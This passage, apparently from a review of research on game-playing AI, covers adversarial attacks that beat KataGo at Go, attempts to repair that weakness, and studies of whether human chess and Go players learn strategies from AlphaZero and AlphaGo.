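With two added stones, the researchers found such a mistake in all 19 AlphaGo Zero self-play games when KataGo used no search, and in 13 of the 19, or 68%, when it used 50 simulations. (The paper's abstract gives 58%, which in the detailed results is the rate for mistaken value estimates.) Each game had on average about 600,000 possible altered positions, and one mistake was enough for a game to count, so these rates do not mean that added stones usually mislead KataGo.

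Many of the mistakes were clear to human players. Three amateurs checked 100 examples and agreed that the added stones were meaningless in 90% of cases. They recognised all the bad moves by networks without search as mistakes, but only 70% of those by agents with search.

Part of the problem seems to be that the network gives too much weight to the latest moves. Its input includes the game's recent history, so the added stones look like the moves just played. When Lan and colleagues averaged KataGo's priors over two orders of the same moves, the success rate of one-stone attacks on the network fell from 84% to 58%.

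In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) object that such positions are unrealistic, because KataGo would have had to play a poor move just before reaching them. Lan and colleagues had no systematic way to lead an agent into the positions during a game.

### Capturing a ring of stones

Wang and colleagues trained an adversary by having it play against a fixed copy of KataGo, which was then the strongest publicly available Go program. The adversary played from the start of the game and could make only legal moves. It learned only from its own moves, and its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Training began with early, weak checkpoints of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as the adversary started to win.

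The first adversary exploited the scoring at the end of the game. Two consecutive passes end a game of Go, and under the computer rules, KataGo received no points for an area that still contained enemy stones, even hopeless ones. The adversary left such stones on the board, and KataGo passed without capturing them. KataGo lost 99.9% of its games without search, but was safe from this trick with at least 32 simulations per move. Lan and colleagues objected that KataGo would have won under the usual human scoring.

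The researchers then prevented KataGo from passing until its moves could no longer affect the result, and trained another adversary, which found a weakness that did not depend on scoring. A player captures a group of connected stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The adversary places a small group, lets KataGo surround it with a ring of connected stones, and then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could often still escape by capturing some of the surrounding stones, but it does not respond until it is too late and loses the whole ring. It estimates its winning chances at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

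Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned the attack from records of the adversary's games and used it without a computer's help. In one game, Pelrine played White against KataGo, which ran 100,000 simulations per move. The inner group was in place by move 36. At move 95, KataGo's best move was to fill the gap in its own ring, so completing the ring was not in itself a mistake. Pelrine had surrounded the ring by move 122, and by move 210 KataGo could no longer save the stones and resigned.

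The trained adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo using 4,096 simulations per move, a setting at which the researchers estimate KataGo is far stronger than any human player. More search made the attack harder but did not stop it. With ten million simulations per move, which can take over an hour on a powerful home computer, KataGo still lost 36 of 50 games. The researchers also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with one million simulations and gave it a billion, but it still chose a losing move in all five.

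By the Elo formula, the adversary's 97.3% score against KataGo corresponds to a lead of more than 600 points. Yet the adversary lost to a novice on the team and reached only a beginner's rank in more than 2,300 games on a public server. A rating based on its games against KataGo would therefore not predict its results against other opponents.

People could use the attack effectively. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on the same server, and won even after giving it nine extra stones at the start. Other players have since used the attack against KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai. The adversary itself transferred less well, winning 6.1% of 132 games against Leela Zero and 3.5% of 142 against ELF OpenGo, probably because it still predicted their replies as if they were KataGo.

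Many programs have this weakness, which is evidence that programs trained in similar ways can share a serious mistake. KataGo's agreement with AlphaGo's move 37 is therefore weaker evidence that the move was good.

### Attempts at repair

David Wu, KataGo's developer, began training it against the attack in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where a ring was already in danger. By May 2023, KataGo with 32 simulations per move won all 50 games against the original adversary. But when Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47% of 400 games against the repaired program with 4,096 simulations.

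In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of this repair and two repairs of their own by training new adversaries against each repaired program.

| Repair | New attack | Program's simulations per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play from ring positions, December 2023 network | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Self-play from ring positions, December 2023 network | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
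| Self-play from attack positions, May 2024 network | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, adversary from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, separately trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Different type of neural network | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

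The win rates show that no repair made its program safe from adversaries, but they can't be used to rank the repairs, because the programs used different amounts of search and the adversaries had different amounts of training. In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then can't capture one in return because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. KataGo had the necessary information, because its input marks the moves that this rule forbids.

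In the nine-round repair, the researchers alternately trained an adversary to beat KataGo and KataGo to beat the adversary. The final KataGo won most of its games against each earlier adversary. The researchers then trained a new adversary with less than 5% of the computation they had used to train KataGo, and it won 81% of games when KataGo used 512 simulations. This attack almost stopped working at 4,096 simulations, so the repair gave some protection. The successful new attacks varied the size of the ring or the stones inside it. People find these differences unimportant, but KataGo's defence did not work reliably against them.

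Wu suggested that KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board through small neighbouring areas, had learned to judge whether a group was safe by a local method that failed for large rings. Tseng and colleagues tested this by training a vision transformer, which isn't restricted to small areas, and found it was vulnerable too. They now consider self-play a likely cause, since an agent playing against a copy of itself may never meet an opponent that exploits the mistake. They haven't tested this explanation. One way would be to train a similar network against a varied population of opponents and then train new adversaries against it.

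The latest KataGo network in these tests dates from May 2024, so they don't show whether networks from 2025 or 2026 still have the weakness. Some researchers have since looked for failures in other ways. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which searches directly for situations in which an agent does badly, without first training an adversary. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) reports experiments, mainly in small poker games, in which an adversary removes some of a self-play agent's available actions. In versions of one poker game, the adversary's advantage over random removal grew from a factor of 2.2 with 50 game states to 4.8 with 5,531. The agents did not recover with further training.

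### Why self-play can hide a weakness

An agent can have a serious weakness and still win almost all its games. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dangerous ring appears in one self-play game in 10,000 and that KataGo mishandles it 90% of the time. The weakness then affects

0.0001 × 0.9 = 0.00009

or about one game in 11,000. Training has little reason to correct it, and someone reading a few hundred games would probably never see it. An adversary that creates a ring in 95% of games would win about 86% of them through the same mistake, although KataGo's policy has not changed at all.

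Self-play games are therefore evidence about how an agent handles the positions that self-play reaches. They could not establish that KataGo reliably evaluates whether a group of stones is safe, because that claim also covers rings that rarely occur in self-play. But the ring attack does not refute an opening or a shoulder hit that works in positions without such a ring, and KataGo's success against strong players is still good evidence for those moves. A Go player who uses KataGo to study a game should check by hand whether the opponent can capture a large group that forms a ring.

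## Whether human players can use the strategies

A chess player who has correctly inferred a principle from AlphaZero's games should find better moves in positions she has never seen. If she improves only in the positions she studied, she has memorised moves. Teaching a strategy to people therefore tests how far an interpretation of the agent's play generalises. A correct interpretation may still fail this test if applying it takes more calculation than a person can manage during a game.

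Schut and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether human players can use the strategies, with four of the best chess players in the world. Other researchers have measured how professional play changed after AlphaGo and AlphaZero appeared.

### Finding concepts in AlphaZero's network

Schut and colleagues looked for ideas that AlphaZero uses and people do not, without naming the ideas first. They represented a concept as a list of numbers, v, called a concept vector. For any position, a layer of the network produces a list of activity levels, z. Multiplying each level by the matching number in v and adding up the results gives a score, v·z, for how strongly the concept is present.

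To find a vector, the researchers compare the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with a line that it rated clearly worse. Let z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ be the activity after t moves of each line. They look for the vector with the smallest total size, |v₁| + |v₂| + …, that satisfies

v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ for every t

If the concept is one that AlphaZero plays to prevent, they reverse the inequality. A vector of zeros would satisfy the conditions as written, so a working version also needs a way to rule it out, such as a minimum gap between the two scores.

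As an invented example, suppose a layer has three units and the minimum gap is 1. After one move, the activity is (2, 5, 1) on the preferred line and (2, 1, 3) on the other. The first unit is equally active on both lines, so it can't contribute to the gap. The second differs by 4, so a weight of 0.25 on that unit alone produces the gap. Using the third unit alone would take a weight of −0.5, which is larger in magnitude, so the solution is (0, 0.25, 0). Minimising the total size of the weights tends to leave most of them at zero. The problem is also convex, so a computer can reliably find the best solution.

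The researchers added more inequalities from worse lines that branch off later in the preferred line. Fewer vectors then fit, and each is less likely to mix several ideas. To find ideas that AlphaZero learned late in training, they chose positions from its games where two versions of the agent, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves.

The researchers chose which layers to search by counting how many independent directions the network's activity covers over 17,184 positions. In the last layer of the network's main body, positions from AlphaZero's games covered 8,269 directions and positions from grandmaster games covered 7,857. At least 412 of AlphaZero's directions therefore lie outside the human ones. This suggests AlphaZero's games contain something the human games lack, but a direction need not be a useful idea. The network was also trained on AlphaZero's games and not on human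 ones, so it may respond in more varied ways to positions like those it was trained on.

### Filtering for teachability and novelty

Most of the vectors found this way are useless to chess players, because they apply to only one position or represent something players already know. The first filter tests whether another network can learn the concept. The researchers collect prototypes, which are positions where the vector scores the preferred line above a worse one at every step. They take an earlier checkpoint of AlphaZero that has the same top move as the final network in fewer than 20% of these positions. They train this checkpoint to match the final network on some of the prototypes and test it on the others.

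A student might improve just because its teacher is stronger, so the researchers trained other students on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The students trained on prototypes improved more, both on new prototypes and on random positions. Fifty passes through a small set of prototypes brought a student to a level that took 10,000 to 250,000 training steps to reach by self-play. The improvement on random positions suggests that part of what they learned was general chess skill rather than the concept.

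The student in these results was a checkpoint from 16,000 training steps, the stage at which Kramnik saw the agent lose material in bad exchanges. Such a weak player is much easier to teach than a grandmaster.

The second filter tests novelty. The researchers reconstruct each concept vector as closely as they can from a set number of directions taken from human games, then from the same number taken from AlphaZero's games. They keep the concept if AlphaZero's directions give a smaller error for every number they try. The comparison probably favours AlphaZero, since the vectors came from positions in its games. It also covers only what people have played, and a grandmaster may know an idea that rarely appears in games.

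The teachability step removed 97.6% of the candidates and the novelty filter removed 27.1% of the rest, so fewer than 2% passed both.

### Two of AlphaZero's quiet moves

One surviving concept explains AlphaZero's queen retreat to c1 in the position where most players would continue attacking Black's weakened king with Rxh5. Schut and colleagues report in the earlier version of their paper that the grandmaster who received this puzzle also chose Rxh5. But according to AlphaZero's analysis, White keeps an advantage only by playing Qc1 and moving the pieces to the queenside, the half of the board where the queens start. This plan gives Black time to reorganise.

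To use this position's lesson in other games, a player needs to know when to leave an attack and switch sides, not just remember the move Qc1. Switching sides every time would be a bad rule, because attacks on a weakened king often succeed. The right condition might be that the attack has stalled and Black's pieces are needed for defence, so they can't follow White's across the board. A player can't identify the condition from one position, because many things are true of it at once, so the researchers taught each concept with several prototypes.

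Another puzzle gives a clearer reason for AlphaZero's choice. The grandmaster played 9. Be3, which develops a bishop to a natural square, while AlphaZero played 9. Bg5. If Black attacks the bishop with 9... h6, it retreats to e3 anyway. The position is then the same as after 9. Be3, except that Black's pawn is on h6 instead of h7. One continuation shows why this matters:

10... O-O 11. Nxd4 exd4 12. Qxd4 Ng4 13. hxg4 Bxd4 14. Bxd4

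White has given up the queen, worth nine points, for a knight and a bishop, together worth six. With the pawn on h6, Black's king is vulnerable and White is better, but without it White is lost. This reversal from a single small change is good evidence that the sacrifice works because of the weakness on h6.

Another puzzle for the same concept looks quite different. AlphaZero played 21. Qd2 and prepared to advance a pawn to b4, in front of its own king. Schut and colleagues admit that it is not immediately clear what the two positions have in common. They describe the concept roughly as using tactical threats to improve the placement of one's pieces and restrain the opponent. A player could know this description and still not find 9. Bg5, so the grandmasters had to learn from the examples.

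### Four grandmasters

The four grandmasters were in the top 0.004% of internationally ranked players, and all held or had held world championship titles. Each worked on a different set of three or four concepts. In the first phase, they solved four puzzles per concept. In the second, they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines. In the last, they solved new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers assigned puzzles to the first or last phase at random and never told the players which concept a puzzle belonged to. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

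| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

For the fourth grandmaster, the published change is +6, which would be right if the last phase had included 16 puzzles. Together, the players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 (25%) to 24 out of 51 (47%). Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. On the concept behind 9. Bg5, one grandmaster went from no correct answers out of four to two.

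The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, which is too small, because 13 whole-number changes with eight rises, two falls and a total of 11 must have a standard error of at least 0.32. The average gain is therefore at most about 2.7 standard errors from zero, which would still be unlikely to arise by chance. A cruder test that only compares the number of rises and falls gives weaker evidence, because chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as eight to two about 11% of the time.

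Counting agreement with AlphaZero as success also gives a grandmaster no credit for finding a different move of equal strength. Players who agree with AlphaZero more often in selected puzzles may not win more games, because in a game they have to notice without prompting that the position calls for an unusual plan.

### Learning a concept or expecting a surprise

The grandmasters might also have improved without learning any of the concepts. After seeing a dozen solutions in which AlphaZero avoided the obvious move, a player may start to distrust obvious moves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a grandmaster always narrows a puzzle to two candidates, one obvious and one surprising, and that AlphaZero's move is always the surprising one. If she chooses the surprising move 25% of the time before the lesson and 50% of the time afterwards, her score improves by about as much as the grandmasters'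 scores did in the study.

Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but reply that players at this level already search for hidden ideas routinely, so a few examples are less likely to change how they look at a position. This is plausible, though the study does not measure the effect. All the test puzzles came from the concepts under study, so a player who had become too fond of strange moves would not have lost points for it. Adding positions where the natural move is best would test whether the players had learned when to use an idea or had mostly become biased towards strange moves.

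The experiment also had no control group, although the experiment with networks did. Researchers could add a similar control for people by showing each grandmaster the solutions for half of her concepts, then testing her on all of them. Improvement on only the taught half would be good evidence that she had learned the concepts, while improvement on both halves would suggest that she had got used to the puzzles or to the kind of moves AlphaZero plays. This design would work even with very few players, because each player is compared with herself.

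Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and say that a larger one is needed to draw firm statistical conclusions. They suggest letting players try their own moves against AlphaZero, so that a grandmaster who prefers Rxh5 could find out what is wrong with it. Retesting the same players some months later would also be useful, since the study did not measure whether the improvement lasts.

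### Professional Go after AlphaGo

Studies of professional play can use much larger samples, but researchers cannot control what the players learn. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021.

The quality of a Go player's decision can be measured by comparing a superhuman program's estimate of the player's chance of winning after the move played with its estimate after the program's own choice. If the program gives 55% after its own move and 52% after a professional's, the professional has lost three percentage points. A decision is novel if the move does not appear in the record of earlier games. After superhuman programs arrived, decision quality improved significantly, and novel moves became more frequent and became associated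 with better decisions.

It is generally reasonable to use a program to judge human moves. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, a study of Go openings up to 2024, puts AlphaGo Zero's rating at 5,185 and reports that no human has passed 3,900. By the Elo formula, a human rated 3,900 would score about one point in 1,600 games against it. But players now train with programs much like the one used to judge their moves. If they copy a mistake these programs share, such as overlooking threats to rings of stones, the measured quality of their moves will go up.

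The results of ordinary games between professionals do not show whether professionals have improved overall, because if they all improved equally, they would still win half their games on average. A better test would be to have professionals play a fixed program with a handicap and see whether they need fewer extra stones than professionals did ten years earlier. The program should be of a different type from the ones they study with.

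The rise in novelty can also be explained in more than one way. If a program finds a new corner sequence and a professional plays it the next day, it is new to the human record, but the player did not invent it. But if everyone memorised the same few sequences, their games would resemble one another for more moves, and novelty would fall once those sequences were known. A lasting rise therefore suggests that players are doing more than memorising the same openings.

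### Copying and understanding

Players seem to have adopted specific moves. In the interview reprinted by Dharna and colleagues, David Silver says that professionals study AlphaGo Zero's corner sequences and that these have become the norm in top-level competition. He also says that players now accept the idea behind move 37 as part of Go knowledge. Poker professionals similarly took up overbets after Libratus.

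*Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (2022) describes how researchers replayed human games from the last 300 years and found that the players' moves matched those of a program similar to AlphaGo Zero more often in more recent games. The match rate rose steeply from 2017, when such a program became publicly available. The slow rise over the centuries cannot be due to programs, so only the steeper rise is evidence of their influence. One hypothesis is that people copy the programs' solutions and pass them on.

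Agreement with the agent's moves does not show whether a player understands them, because she could have memorised them. The difference should appear later in the game. If the opponent has two reasonable replies at each turn, a player who wants to memorise ten turns ahead needs 2¹⁰, or 1,024, lines, and for 20 turns she needs about a million. Memory can therefore cover an opening but not much of the game after it. Memorised corner sequences in Go are more widely useful, since the same sequence can occur in many games whatever is happening elsewhere on the board, but the player still has to judge which sequence suits the rest of the position.

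Shin and colleagues also ran tests that count against memorisation as an explanation for their results. Any study of this kind can usefully compare moves that match the program's choice with moves that differ from it. Memorisation alone should not improve the moves that differ, so if those also lose fewer percentage points than before, the players have learned something that carries over to new positions.

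### AlphaGo's games or the analysis programs

Even if players gained real understanding, it might not have come from AlphaGo's games. From March 2016, anyone could study its games against Lee Sedol, but from 2017, players could also run a strong program on their own computers. Unlike a recorded game, a program can analyse any position a player enters and show her immediately if an idea fails. The improvement is not good evidence that people can learn strategies by reading an agent's games if programs caused it.

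Two studies help to separate these influences. The first, *How Does AI Improve Human Decision-Making?* by Choi and colleagues, examined an AI-powered Go program. According to the summary in *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024), decision quality in Go stayed fairly stable until a free deep-learning program came out in early 2017. Decision quality then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year and levelled off at a gain of two points in less than two years. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones.

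If studying AlphaGo's games had been enough, quality should have begun to rise in 2016. This argument is only suggestive, because the program was released less than a year after the match, and players may have needed that time to absorb the games.

The other study, also by Shin and colleagues, compared Go players serving in the Korean army, who had no access to such programs, with players who had access. According to Bilalić and colleagues, the soldiers did not improve significantly, but their peers did. The soldiers presumably knew about AlphaGo, so this suggests that the programs caused the difference. Army life could also have held the soldiers back, for example by leaving them less time to practise or fewer strong opponents. If soldiers who served before 2017 fell behind their peers by a similar amount, the lack of programs would not explain the whole difference.

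Together, the two studies suggest that most of the measured improvement more likely came from access to programs than from AlphaGo's games. The games may still have persuaded players that moves they had rejected were worth investigating, an effect that these averages would hardly show. The programs have since become what *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* describes as ubiquitous tools for teaching and reviewing games. The paper's database for 2016 to 2024 has 31,559 games by 1,852 human players, which is plenty of material for tracing how a particular sequence spread from player to player.

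### Chess players after AlphaZero

Chess players initially had much less material from AlphaZero to study. DeepMind released ten games in December 2017 and about 200 more a year later, and the book *Game Changer* came out in January 2019. Leela Chess Zero, a free program built on the same approach, came out in 2018, and Stockfish added a neural network in 2020.

Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, said in June 2019 that his "hero AlphaZero" had influenced him and that his playing style had become very different. This is only one player's account, and players can misjudge what has changed their play. Carlsen had also advanced his rook's pawn the way AlphaZero does as early as 2007, so at least one habit people associate with AlphaZero was not new to him.

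Bilalić and colleagues measured the quality of elite chess play by comparing more than 11.6 million decisions by elite players, including the top 20 in the world from 1985 to 2021, with the moves that the best chess programs recommend. Quality improved fairly steadily over the whole period, and neural-network programs had no significant effect on the best players. The only marked acceleration was among the youngest top players in the late 1990s, when powerful home computers and the internet spread. However, the researchers write in their introduction that the best players also improved markedly in the late 2010s, which contradicts the statement in their abstract that the recent programs have not had a significant impact, "at least, not yet".

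The contrast with Go is probably due to chess players' earlier access to superhuman programs. By the early 2000s, leading chess players already said that they could not beat the best programs on an ordinary computer, so they had trained with superhuman opponents for well over a decade before AlphaZero. Go players had nothing comparable until 2016. A grandmaster who switched to an even stronger program therefore had much less to gain than a Go professional who got a superhuman program for the first time. This explanation fits an older comparison from the 1980s, when West German chess players, who had access to chess computers, improved more than Soviet players, who did not. Those machines were too weak to help elite players much, but ordinary players could practise against them at any time.

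An effect is also hard to find because the study's data end in 2021, three years after Leela Chess Zero appeared and one year after Stockfish changed. Elite players already make few bad moves, so there is little room for a measurable gain.

A measure of quality could also miss the change Carlsen describes. If two moves are about equally good, a player can switch from one to the other and change style completely without any change in measured quality. Finding out whether players adopted AlphaZero's ideas requires looking for the ideas themselves. Schut and colleagues cite *AlphaZero Ideas* (González-Díaz and Palacios-Huerta, 2022) as raising preliminary questions about whether players have been adopting them.

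A simple first test would be to compare how often each top player pushed a rook's pawn to the fifth rank or beyond in the middlegame before December 2017 and after January 2019. A rise alone would not show that players had learned the strategy from AlphaZero, since conventional programs may have come to recommend the same advance and chess fashions change anyway. Stronger evidence would be a rise only in the kinds of position where AlphaZero plays the advance, because players who had merely picked up the habit would push the pawn more often in other positions too.
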